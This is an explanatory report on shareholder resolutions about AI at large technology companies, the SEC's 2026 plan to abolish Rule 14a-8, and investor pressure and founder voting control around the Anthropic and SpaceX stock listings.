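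The much larger drop in 2025 is harder to explain in this way. Some of that year's requests were very unpopular too. At Alphabet, a resolution on discrimination by generative AI won about 57 million votes out of 12.5 billion, according to vote counts reproduced by Equibles, a financial data site. But if every unpopular request won 0.5% and all the others still averaged 21.4%, the unpopular ones would have to make up more than half of the year's resolutions to bring the average down to 9.8%. Even the climate request at Amazon, which won more than twice the average support for 2025, fell short of the 2024 average. Investors must also have become less willing to support ordinary AI requests.

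They were turning against environmental and social resolutions generally at the time, for the political and regulatory reasons that also hurt climate resolutions. But Mishra reports that, across all US companies, support for AI resolutions, apart from a few on environmental subjects, fell less sharply than support for other environmental and social resolutions. The two findings are compatible because ISS counted many more companies and used a broader definition, which included resolutions that never mentioned AI if AI was central to the company's business.

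Investors may also have come to think that the largest companies already publish enough. When shareholders requested reports on AI risks in 2023, such reports barely existed. By 2026 Alphabet could list an annual progress report, technical documents for each major model and its filings under European law. An investor with a hundred resolutions to vote on in a week may consider only the length of that list.

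### Alphabet's vote without its founders

Official results understate outside investors' support for resolutions at Alphabet and Meta because both companies have multi-class shares, some of which carry more votes than others. Alphabet's Class A shares have one vote each, its Class B shares have ten, and its Class C shares have none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares, which gave them 52.9% of the voting power at the 2026 meeting. Mark Zuckerberg's shares gave him 60.8% of the voting power at Meta.

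Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class, but the filed figures allow an estimate of how everyone else voted on the training data resolution.

1. Alphabet had 5,824 million Class A shares and 836 million Class B shares. That makes 5,824 + (836 × 10), or about 14,181 million votes.
2. The founders held 52.9% of these, or about 7,502 million votes.
3. Shareholders cast 1,511 million votes for the resolution and 10,807 million against it, and abstained with about 52 million, for a total of 12,370 million.
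4. If the founders cast all of their votes against it, other shareholders accounted for 12,370 − 7,502 = 4,868 million.
5. Support among those other shareholders was therefore 1,511 ÷ 4,868, or about 31%.

The founders held 52.9% of all possible votes, but on this estimate they cast about 61% of those counted, because some other shareholders did not vote. Dividing 12.3% by the 47.1% of voting power that the founders did not hold would be quicker, but the result, 26%, is too low because it counts votes that were not cast.

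The estimate assumes that the founders voted all their shares and followed the board's recommendation. This is likely, because both are directors, but not certain. If they left some shares unvoted, other investors cast more of the votes against, and support among those investors was below 31%. It could not have been below about 23%, because investors other than the founders held only 6,679 million votes in total. The calculation counts abstentions as votes against, as Alphabet does, which is why Alphabet's official result is 12.2% and Glass Lewis gives 12.3%.

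*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* arrives at 37.6% by removing every Class B share and not just those of the founders. This leaves out other insiders and early investors too, so it answers a slightly different question. Using the founders-only method, the results for all five AI-related resolutions are:

| Request at Alphabet, 2026 | Lead filer | All votes | Without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
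| Training data | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.2% | 31% |
| Misinformation | Vancity | 9.3% | 24% |
| Climate goals and data centres | Trillium | 7.3% | 19% |
| Board oversight of AI | SHARE | 3.7% | 9% |
| Water use | Inspire Investing | 1.5% | 4% |

All five resolutions would have failed even without the founders' votes. Founder control doesn't explain the decline in support since 2024, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin held most of Alphabet's votes then too. Amazon has no share class that gives its founder extra votes, and its most popular AI resolution in 2026 won only 18.4% of the vote.

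The founders' votes affect whether a subject can return. The training data resolution won 12.4% in 2025, a figure also given in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, and 12.3% in 2026. A subject needs 15% in its second vote to return, so Alphabet may now exclude it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* says the resolution can return in 2027, but the paper applies the 15% test to a third vote instead of the second. Among shareholders other than the founders, the resolution would have passed the test easily. Meta may exclude its version for the same reason. A resolution on dangerous capabilities should count as a new subject at both companies, and would then need only 5% in its first vote to return.

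Filers at other companies also exclude insiders' votes when they report results. A co-filer of the Microsoft resolution, quoted by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, says that 56% of investors other than insiders voted for a human rights assessment at Palantir, a data analysis company with many government customers. Filers prefer the adjusted figure, and it helps show what outside investors want. But Alphabet's founders have the power to remove its board, so the board still answers to them.

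### The filings for 2027

The next vote is on the customer misuse resolution at Microsoft, on December 8, 2026. The resolution's filers hold more than $300 million in shares, compared with $80 million a year earlier. Microsoft has no controlling founder, so the result should show fairly directly whether investors still want to know how well the company's checks work.

SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, has filed resolutions for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and the software company Oracle. The group's web page *Artificial Intelligence*, which lists the four filings under November 30, 2026, mentions that even the leading AI developers acknowledge "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society". In the resolutions, the group instead asks whether the companies' spending on AI is making money.

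At Amazon, SOC Investment Group (2026) wants to know the return on the company's investments in data centres, its own AI models and AI developers, and how much future revenue Amazon would need to match its average performance over the past ten years. According to the resolution, Amazon's annual capital spending has grown from $4.6 billion in 2015 to around $220 billion in 2026, and the company spent $42 billion more cash than it took in over the latest twelve months. SOC says none of the four companies has disclosed how much revenue its AI products bring in.

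This demand is better drafted than most of the earlier ones. A company can't satisfy it by describing its principles; it has to give numbers that investors could compare with later accounts. The demand may also attract large asset managers that have stopped supporting social resolutions, since any shareholder wants to know whether $220 billion is well spent. The companies could object that investment returns are ordinary business, or that the figures would help competitors, although SOC's text lets Amazon leave out proprietary information.

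The answers could have some indirect value for people concerned about safety. A company that needs a large jump in AI revenue to justify its spending has a stronger motive to release models quickly, and outsiders can now only guess how large that jump must be. But shareholders may never get to vote on the question at Amazon, where none of the seven resolutions it sought to exclude in 2026 reached the ballot.

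## The US regulator's plan to abolish the shareholder resolution rule

Amazon kept all seven of those resolutions off its 2026 ballot after SEC staff stopped ruling on most disputes of this kind. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8.

### The staff's withdrawal in November 2025

On November 17, 2025, SEC staff announced that they would no longer give a view on most requests to exclude resolutions. Deloitte's *SEC Releases Statement Related to Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2025) quotes the staff's main reason, a shortage of time and resources "following the lengthy government shutdown" that autumn. Staff also thought companies already had enough published guidance from them.

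A company could still get a letter by declaring, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the resolution out. Staff would then reply that they did not object, relying only on the company's word. Zepralka and colleagues counted about 191 exclusion notices by the middle of 2026. Staff sent such a letter in 158 cases, and companies asked for no reply in 15 and withdrew the other 18. Staff refused no requests, whereas a year earlier they had refused almost a third of those they answered.

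Staff made one exception, which was that they would still rule on whether state law allowed shareholders to vote on a resolution at all. In a speech that October, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had encouraged companies to argue that Delaware law does not allow advisory resolutions. He had "high confidence" that staff would agree if a lawyer's opinion supported the argument, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such a ruling would have let Delaware companies exclude nearly every request for a report. But no company tried the argument, according to a footnote in the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026). With that statement, issued in August, staff ended the exception and stopped sending letters of any kind.

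### What companies did without a referee

Shareholders submitted about 789 resolutions in 2026, down 17% from 951 in 2025. The staff's withdrawal may have discouraged some filers, but environmental filings were already falling before it.

The exclusion rate stayed at about a quarter because two changes roughly cancelled out. Ising, Mueller and colleagues (2026) report in *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* that companies made more than 378 requests to exclude resolutions in 2025 and excluded about 200. In 2026 companies tried about half as often but nearly always succeeded.

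Companies probably tried to exclude resolutions less often because an excluded filer might now sue. Zepralka and colleagues think this threat strongly influenced many companies. Filers brought only six lawsuits in the 2026 season, compared with the 166 exclusions that Gibson Dunn counted. A pension fund or a union can afford a lawsuit, but someone with $2,000 of shares can't, so the threat protects large filers far better than small ones.

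In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder resolutions. SEC staff agreed with it on five, the filers withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. At the same rate, two or three of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026 would have gone to a vote. Glass Lewis thinks the lack of SEC review made a significant difference at Amazon. Alphabet filed one exclusion notice in each year, while Meta filed two in 2025 and none in 2026.

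In January 2026, the Council of Institutional Investors' *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026) asked the SEC to reverse the change by the end of the season. SEC staff instead extended it in August. According to IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026), the council's Glenn Davis then argued that resolutions give directors an inexpensive "pulse check" on shareholders' views.

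### Why average support rose

Average support for shareholder resolutions rose from 24.3% in 2025 to 27.9% in 2026, according to data from Broadridge, a company that processes shareholder votes (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). Much of the rise probably came from a change in what shareholders voted on, so it is less encouraging for filers than it looks.

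The number of environmental and social resolutions that reached a vote fell by 47%. These resolutions get much less support than those on corporate governance, such as requests for an independent chair, so average support rises when fewer of them reach a vote.

Suppose shareholders vote on 50 governance resolutions, which average 34% support, and 50 others, which average 14%. The overall average is 24%. The next year, they vote on 50 governance resolutions again but only 27 others, and average support for each group stays the same. The overall average rises to 27%.

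Other results were worse for filers. Zepralka and colleagues found that 36 of 425 resolutions had won a majority by the time they wrote, compared with 68 of 570 in 2025. For requests that companies disclose their political spending, Broadridge reports average support of 42%, but Zepralka and colleagues found that all 14 that had gone to a vote failed, after six of 16 passed the year before. Broadridge counts only shares held through brokers and banks, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, these requests do far better than those about AI.

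### The SEC's case for abolishing the rule

The SEC proposed abolishing the rule on September 16, 2026, arguing mainly that it never had the power to make it. Congress let the SEC regulate how companies ask shareholders for their votes, but in the SEC's view, what shareholders may vote on is a matter for the state where a company is incorporated. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, writes that the plan "is not an attempt by the Commission to silence shareholders", who could still propose whatever state law and a company's governing documents allow.

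The SEC saw this differently when the rule was new. Ising and colleagues quote its chairman in 1943, who told Congress that a shareholder could once address a meeting but now "can only address the assembled proxies". He thought shareholders needed full information and the chance to act when they filled in the proxy form, because that was when they made their decision. On this view, the rule's purpose is to inform voters, which is the SEC's job. The present SEC can reply that the rule has grown well beyond that. States had little law on which resolutions were proper, so the SEC developed its own, including the ordinary business test and its changing exceptions.

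The SEC also gives policy reasons, which may help the plan survive if a court rejects the argument about authority. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), a short fact sheet, claims that the rule has discouraged states from writing their own laws and is now used to influence companies' dealings with shareholders in a way nobody intended in 1942. Atkins adds that states now compete to attract companies, and that this competition should lead them to design better rules.

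The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per resolution. Critics of the rule also complain that a few activists use it at everyone else's expense. Ising and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, note that the ten most active filers submitted a substantial majority of the resolutions in 2025.

### The opponents' case

McRitchie objects that the SEC estimated the rule's costs in dollars but not its benefits. He cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe in which a company's shares gained an extra 1.3% when a governance resolution passed. The technology companies that received resolutions in 2026 had a median value of $61 billion, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). A 1.3% gain at a company of that size is worth nearly $800 million, about 16,000 times the SEC's estimate of the cost of a resolution.

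That comparison makes the rule look better than it is, because most resolutions fail. The research also concerns governance, so it is weak evidence of the value of a report on AI risks, and no request for one has passed at the big technology companies. But even the SEC's own figure of $49,000 a time is tiny for companies of this size, so the rule would not have to produce much useful information to justify the cost.

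McRitchie's second objection is that boards can often rewrite a company's bylaws without asking shareholders. If state law leaves the rules for shareholder resolutions to the bylaws, directors could set the conditions for resolutions that criticise them. A shareholder who disliked the new conditions would have to meet them before proposing a change.

Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors on environmental issues, and SOC Investment Group also oppose the plan. The comment period closed on November 20, and by December 1 the SEC had not held its final vote. McRitchie thinks the vote could come before the 2027 season, and wants the current rule to keep applying to resolutions that shareholders have already filed. Experts cited in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) say lawsuits could also delay the change.

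### Votes on resolutions left off the company's card

Under state law, shareholders can already propose a resolution another way, by giving the company advance notice and raising it at the meeting. To win votes, they also have to write and send out their own proxy statement and collect votes on their own proxy card.

If they send it to the holders of enough shares to pass the resolution, the company can either print the resolution on its own card or leave it off and lose the right to vote on that resolution with the proxies the company collects. In 2024 two union organisations used this method for five advisory resolutions at the mining company Warrior Met Coal, and the company put all five on its card.

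The SEC's plan would weaken this method too. Management could leave such a resolution off its card and still vote against it on behalf of every shareholder who returned the card without ticking a box to forbid this. Suppose a company has 100 votes. Holders of 15 use the filer's card to vote in favour, holders of 80 return the company's card, and the rest do nothing. If holders of ten of those 80 votes tick the box, management casts the other 70 against the resolution, which loses by 70 to 15 even though the company's card didn't mention it. At present, management could use those 80 votes only if its card listed the resolution and let shareholders choose how to vote on it.

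The SEC argues that the current rule pressures companies into printing resolutions that no law requires them to print, and that the box would give shareholders a new choice. Management can already vote shareholders' proxies when a filer has sent its material to only a few holders, and the box would let shareholders opt out of that. But many shareholders will probably ignore a box about resolutions they can't see.

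The SEC (2026) announced a separate proposal the same day to stop accepting Notices of Exempt Solicitation, which campaigners file to publish their arguments to other shareholders.

### What Texas and Delaware would allow

Texas has the clearest rules. Since September 2025, the state has let eligible companies limit resolutions to shareholders who have held $1 million of voting shares, or 3% of the company, for at least six months. Filers must also solicit votes from holders of at least 67% of the voting power. These limits do not apply to director nominations.

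The $1 million threshold is 500 times the lowest federal one. It would stop most individuals and many small religious orders, but a large pension fund could meet it easily. The 67% requirement may be a bigger obstacle for such a fund, because the filer must campaign among most of the company's shareholders. But the six-month holding period is shorter than the federal minimum of a year, so a large investor could act sooner at a newly listed Texas company if only the state's test applied.

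It is not yet clear whether a Texas company can enforce these limits against a filer who meets the federal test. Foley & Lardner expects the courts to decide (*Texas Leads the Way*, 2025). Abolishing the federal rule would remove the conflict and leave only the Texas limits.

Delaware matters more because about two thirds of S&P 500 companies are incorporated there, according to ESG Dive. Its statute lets shareholders deal with "any other proper business" at an annual meeting, but no court has settled whether that includes advising the board. Kyle Pinder, a lawyer in Delaware, argues that shareholders have no inherent right to propose advisory resolutions.

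Delaware's highest court has accepted that shareholders can vote on some binding changes to the bylaws. In 2008 it considered a bylaw that would have required a company to reimburse the costs of people who ran rival candidates for its board. The court held that this was a proper subject for a vote but that the bylaw would be illegal, because it could force directors to spend money against the company's interests. Delaware shareholders therefore have a clearer legal basis for proposing certain binding rules than for requesting a report. A new ruling could settle the status of advisory resolutions, though *Atkins on Challenges to Non-Binding Shareholder Proposals & DE/TX Law* points out that the court might limit it to the topic of the case before it.

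Delaware could also write a new law. Researchers there are surveying companies and investors about the current system, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Restraint on Shareholder Proposals to Stoke State Competition*. Some investors fear a "race to bottom", in which states attract companies by restricting shareholders. Proposals to move a company's legal home to another state usually come from its managers, so states have reason to please managers. In 2026, ten companies asked their shareholders to approve a move from Delaware to Texas, up from none in 2025. Cooley estimates that 88% of proposals since 2024 to move from Delaware to Texas or Nevada have passed, despite winning only 43% support on average from shareholders other than insiders. Many of the companies had a controlling shareholder.

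Companies could also choose to keep printing resolutions. A precedent is proxy access for director candidates, which spread from six companies to about 800 through their own bylaws after a court struck down a federal rule on it. But shareholders won much of that access by filing resolutions under Rule 14a-8, and they could not use that rule to win a right to file resolutions once it was abolished. Ising and colleagues also advise companies against simply copying Rule 14a-8, because they consider its ownership thresholds too low.

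### What would be left

Shareholders would still vote on directors, but a vote against a director doesn't show the board which question it failed to answer, so campaigners would have to state their reasons publicly. Directors won 95.4% support on average in 2026, and only about one in eight got 90% or less. A campaign that pushed a director below 90% would stand out, even if the director kept the seat.

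Without the rule, investors could still write letters and request meetings, but a board would have less reason to reply. Exxon and Apple made concessions just before the deadline for filing another resolution. If the rule were abolished, a company that ignored a letter might face no resolution the following year unless the investor paid for a separate proxy campaign. Question lists would be less affected because they never depended on the rule.

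Shareholders could still propose binding bylaw amendments where state law allows them, but would usually have to pay to put them to other shareholders. Such amendments also suit only some demands. A bylaw could perhaps set out how the board must review a decision to release an AI model, but one that dictated the decision would probably be illegal in Delaware.

Other countries have their own rules, such as Britain's Companies Act 2006, which lets the holders of 5% of the votes require a public company to circulate a resolution for its annual meeting. A group of 100 shareholders can do the same if their shares have an average of at least £100 paid up per person. These rights depend on where a company is incorporated, so they don't apply to the large US developers. Shareholders could use the equivalent rights at foreign companies that fund or supply those developers, such as SoftBank, the Japanese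 group that has invested heavily in OpenAI, though these companies could disclose only what they know and are free to share.

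## Investor demands around the Anthropic and SpaceX listings

Anthropic and SpaceX both listed in 2026, the year the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Even if the rule survives, their new shareholders would have to wait at least a year to use it. But investors can press a company before it lists, while it still needs them to buy its shares. SOC Investment Group and New York City's comptroller both tried this with Anthropic, but neither got the delay it asked for.

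### Why companies are easier to press before they list

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time. It has a few weeks to find buyers, and if too many hold back, it must cut the price, sell fewer shares or wait. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reports that in early November 2026, with technology shares falling, potential buyers doubted that Anthropic could list that month. Some wanted a valuation closer to $1 trillion than the reported $1.5 trillion, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Faces Investor Pushback Amid AI Stock Selloff*.

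The company must also publish a prospectus, which describes its business and the risks of investing in it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the prospectus contains a false statement on an important matter, or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose investors buy 800 million shares at $83, and the price falls to $50 when they learn that the prospectus left out a serious safety failure. The company could owe them up to $33 a share, or about $26 billion.

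The directors and the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, may also have to pay unless they can show that they investigated properly. Writing to an underwriter about a specific omission can therefore be useful even if the bank never replies, because the bank will find it harder to argue later that it had no reason to look into it.

A company does not have to publish everything investors would like to know. Warning of a danger also reduces its legal risk, so lawyers list many possible disasters in prospectuses. Readers learn that a disaster could happen, but not how likely the company thinks it is.

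### What Anthropic's prospectus disclosed

Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on October 26, 2026, only 24 days before its shares began trading on November 19. According to the prospectus, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of the people the company affects and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A separate trust elects most of the directors, and the founders control most other votes.

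*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) says the filing also shows who can pause a model's release. This is among the most useful things to ask a developer, and Anthropic could be sued if the answer in its filing is false. Sharma thinks investors should also find out whether that authority would remain in place if Anthropic missed a revenue target.

The pressure to meet such a target could be severe. *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026) cites nearly $900 billion of spending commitments from the footnotes to Anthropic's accounts, most of them running into the 2030s. Future leases for computing and infrastructure alone come to $417 billion, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that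 terms in the filing's exhibits also allow Google to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Delaying a model could therefore cost Anthropic some of its financing as well as sales.

Anthropic says less in the filing about the dangers of its models, though it does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI safety, objects in his close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice". He thinks it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. The founders' letter that Anthropic published with the filing has a similar emphasis, at least in the passage Anthropic chose for its IPO website. There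 the founders promise faster growth and cures for major diseases, and they hint at danger only in the phrase "if managed well".

Mowshowitz also found two statements about the company's plans that matter more than its tone. Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whatever its competitors do, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. It also plans to use its models to help build better models, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A buyer learns from these statements that Anthropic is unlikely to stop on its own. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety published a statement attacking the company for warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners. They were not acting as investors, but investors could read the statement the day before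 trading began.

### The requests for a delay

SOC Investment Group wrote to nearly everyone involved in Anthropic's listing. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The table lists the main requests from SOC and Levine.

| Date in 2026 | From and to | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | SOC to Anthropic | Delay the listing over safety concerns | No delay |
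| Mid-October | Levine to Amodei | Pause the listing until Anthropic has answered concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development | Anthropic contacted Levine, but did not pause |
| October 21 | SOC to Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley | Postpone the listing | No postponement |
| November 2 | Levine, in a renewed warning | Deal with AI risks and governance, including weak shareholder rights, before listing | Share structure essentially unchanged |
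| November 10 | SOC to prospective investors | Be cautious about buying | Shares sold above the expected price |

The September request appears in Investing.com's *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*, and SOC Investment Group lists its later letters on its website.

Levine oversees pension funds that hold $330 billion in assets and provide for more than 750,000 people. Amodei had called on the whole industry to develop its most advanced models more slowly, and Levine replied that the same caution should apply to the timing of the listing, according to the Chinese financial site East Money (2026). Levine also warned that a catastrophic safety incident after the listing could sharply lower the share price, according to another Chinese site, JRJ (2026).

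Anthropic opened a line of communication with Levine within days, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). On October 15, the same week as his letter, it announced that it would give METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the same access as its own staff to assess the risks of its models. Anthropic would probably have done this without Levine's letter, since Amodei had proposed in September to put outside auditors inside the leading developers, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had supported the idea.

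Al Bayan (2026) reported that Levine renewed his warning on November 2 and added a complaint about shareholder rights. By then he could read the proposed share structure, which Anthropic had not made public when he first wrote. The company described essentially the same structure in its *S-1/A-2* (2026), an amended prospectus filed eight days later.

Levine had little to bargain with. New York City had less than $10 million invested in Anthropic through private markets, according to Wallstreetcn, citing CNBC. That is about 0.003% of the pension assets he oversees. He could have threatened not to buy shares in the offering, but plenty of other investors wanted them. The amended prospectus estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company sold shares at $83 and that they closed at $88.91 on November 20. Anthropic expected to keep about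 $117 billion from the offering and a private sale held at the same time.

Even the investors who only wanted a lower price seem to have got little. Lichtenberg reports that a block of 846.8 million shares made up about 5% of Anthropic, which implies some 16.9 billion shares. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.4 trillion, much closer to the $1.5 trillion those investors had resisted than to the $1 trillion they wanted.

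Some of the largest buyers also had business reasons to want Anthropic to succeed. Google invested about $10 billion, and the chip company Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of shares. Pension funds that track a stock index normally have to buy a company's shares once the index includes it, so they can't credibly threaten to refuse for long.

Granting SOC and Levine's request could also have cost Anthropic much of that $117 billion if the delay was long and the market kept falling. They could instead have asked Anthropic to add a paragraph to the prospectus, at almost no cost, stating how often anyone had used the power to pause a release and what happened to the model afterwards. Investors at Exxon were far more willing to support a request for information than a request to change policy, and a company with buyers waiting may have the same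 preference. Anthropic might have refused either request, but buyers would at least have learned something if it left a question about a specific fact unanswered.

### Who controls the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares. The public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The single Class F share belongs to a company owned by seven co-founders. It has no claim on profits, but it carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, no matter how many more shares Anthropic issues. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, is not one of the seven, as Dina (2026) notes in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

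Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. These shares would generally convert to Class A shares if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. The buyer could then vote, but all Class A shares together could never carry more than 49.9% of the vote.

Suppose a shareholder proposes a resolution asking for a report on dangerous capabilities. Of 1,000 total votes, the Class A shares have 499 and the Class F share has 501. If every Class A share supports the resolution and the founders use the Class F share to oppose it, the resolution loses 501 to 499.

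In practice a resolution would lose by more, because the founders also own Class A shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg. Together the seven hold 1.68 billion Class A shares, or roughly 10% of the company's 16.9 billion shares. Their share of the Class A vote is at least that large, since Class N shares don't vote. The founders therefore control at least 50.1% plus a tenth of 49.9% of the vote, or about 55%. Even if every other voter backed a resolution, it would get only about 45%.

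The filing warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. The one exception is when no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share. Its votes then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the Class A shares vote 60% in favour and 40% against, the Class F share adds about 301 votes in favour and 200 against, and the resolution passes with 60%. A deadlock would probably require a founder to abstain or leave the group, because if all seven vote yes or no, one side will always have at least four votes.

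The Class F share also makes it harder for a subject to return to the ballot, because its votes count towards the result. The next table shows how much Class A support a resolution would need to meet the current resubmission tests if the founders voted the Class F share against it.

| Overall support needed to return | If all Class A votes are cast | If 70% of Class A votes are cast |
|---|---|---|
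| 5%, after one vote | 10% | 12% |
| 15%, after two votes | 30% | 37% |
| 25%, after three or more | 50% | 61% |

The most popular AI resolution at Alphabet in 2026 won about 31% of the vote outside the founders' holdings. If a resolution at Anthropic won the same support from Class A holders with 70% turnout, shareholders could resubmit it after its first vote but not after its second.

Campaigning against directors would be no easier. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Four of the five trustee seats are filled, and the trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity. The founders' 50.1% decides the election of the other directors. Public shareholders could not win board seats as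 Engine No. 1 did at Exxon, even if they all voted for the same candidates.

The Class F share disappears if the group has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Ordinary resolutions could then pass with a majority of Class A votes, but the trust would still choose most of the board.

### SpaceX

SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026 and listed on June 12, raising $75 billion. SOC had written to the SEC in May about SpaceX's accounting, and on June 4 it urged investors to be cautious. Its most relevant complaint, sent to the SEC on June 16, was that the company's listing documents omitted the departure of xAI's co-founders after the takeover, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Investors in an AI developer would want to know if the people who built it were leaving. But the shares had already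 been trading for four days, so the complaint came too late to affect who bought them in the offering. It could still help buyers who later sued over the omission.

Before the listing, SpaceX gave its founder, Elon Musk, shares with extra votes, which let a founder keep control with a fairly small stake. If each carried ten votes, as Alphabet's Class B shares do, and all other shares carried one, a founder would need only about 9.1% of a company's shares to match the votes of everyone else. A founder with more than half the votes can defeat any resolution.

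SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. If a company adopts Texas's optional limits on shareholder resolutions, anyone filing one must seek votes from holders of at least 67% of the voting power. If the founder has more than a third of the votes, filers would have to ask the founder for support. Texas companies can also stop shareholders with less than 3% of the shares from suing directors on the company's behalf.

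A newly listed company could protect itself further by requiring shareholders to take their claims to private arbitration instead of court. In September 2025 the SEC said it would no longer hold up a listing because of such a requirement. A shareholder who thought the company had hidden a safety problem when it wrote its prospectus might then have to argue the case alone and in private. Court cases have been one of the main ways for outsiders to learn whether a company's disclosures were true, but arbitration usually leaves no public record.

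### OpenAI and the rights of private investors

OpenAI has not listed. It filed a confidential draft of its listing documents on June 9, according to Tech Jack Solutions, and SOC still describes its offering as planned. Ordinary investors therefore can't file resolutions at OpenAI, but they can question the company before it sells shares. They may have little time once the prospectus is public, because a company only has to publish it 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anyone who wants particular safety information in the prospectus would do better to ask while OpenAI is still revising the draft.

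Large investors in private companies can also negotiate a contractual right to information when they invest. These contracts commonly entitle them to regular accounts and an annual budget, and sometimes to visit the company and question its managers. Small investors and those who invest through a fund often get none of these rights. The rights usually end when the company lists, because it then has to publish regular reports. US rules generally forbid listed companies from giving important information to selected investors without publishing it.

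An investor could use such a contract to ask for the results of dangerous-capability tests, or for prompt notice of serious incidents. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors just before it filed its own confidential draft in June, and those investors could have asked for a lot in return. The contract terms that Rijo highlights concern money and ownership, such as a 12% cap on Amazon's stake. Safety information obtained this way would normally be confidential, but an investor who learned of a problem could press the company to fix it or refuse to provide more money.

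### When new shareholders can file resolutions

Under the current federal rule, someone who bought $25,000 of SpaceX shares on its first day of trading can file a resolution starting June 12, 2027. For Anthropic, the date is November 19, 2027. A buyer with $15,000 of shares must wait until 2028, and one with $2,000 until 2029. Employees and early investors who already owned voting shares might be able to file sooner.

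Investors who buy Anthropic shares on the first day of trading will become eligible to file a resolution close to the likely deadline for the 2028 meeting. If the company sends its first proxy statement on April 20, 2027, the deadline will be December 22, and these investors will have about a month to file. If it sends the statement before March 18, the deadline will pass before they qualify, and they will first be able to file for the 2029 meeting.

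All these dates assume that Rule 14a-8 stays in force. If the SEC abolishes it, Anthropic's shareholders will depend on Delaware law and the company's bylaws. At SpaceX, someone who bought $1 million of shares on the first day would meet the six-month Texas test on December 12, 2026, but would still have to campaign for votes at their own expense.

### Does founder control make Anthropic safer?

The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Anthropic has long argued that its safety mission requires concentrated control. A developer that delays a model loses sales, and shareholders who care mainly about returns could replace the directors who allowed the delay. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, said in a personal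 capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept pushing ahead.

Shareholders' past votes also support this argument. The Alphabet shareholders whose votes the founders don't control rejected every AI resolution in 2026. In its newest resolutions, SOC asks technology companies whether their AI spending makes money. Nobody has yet shown that ordinary shareholders would make a frontier developer more cautious if they had the votes.

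The Class F share protects the founders' decisions whether they are cautious or reckless. The founders' financial stake is also large: their 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would still leave about $4 billion. The founders can also change their minds about safety. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, and the organisers of the November statement cited that decision against it.

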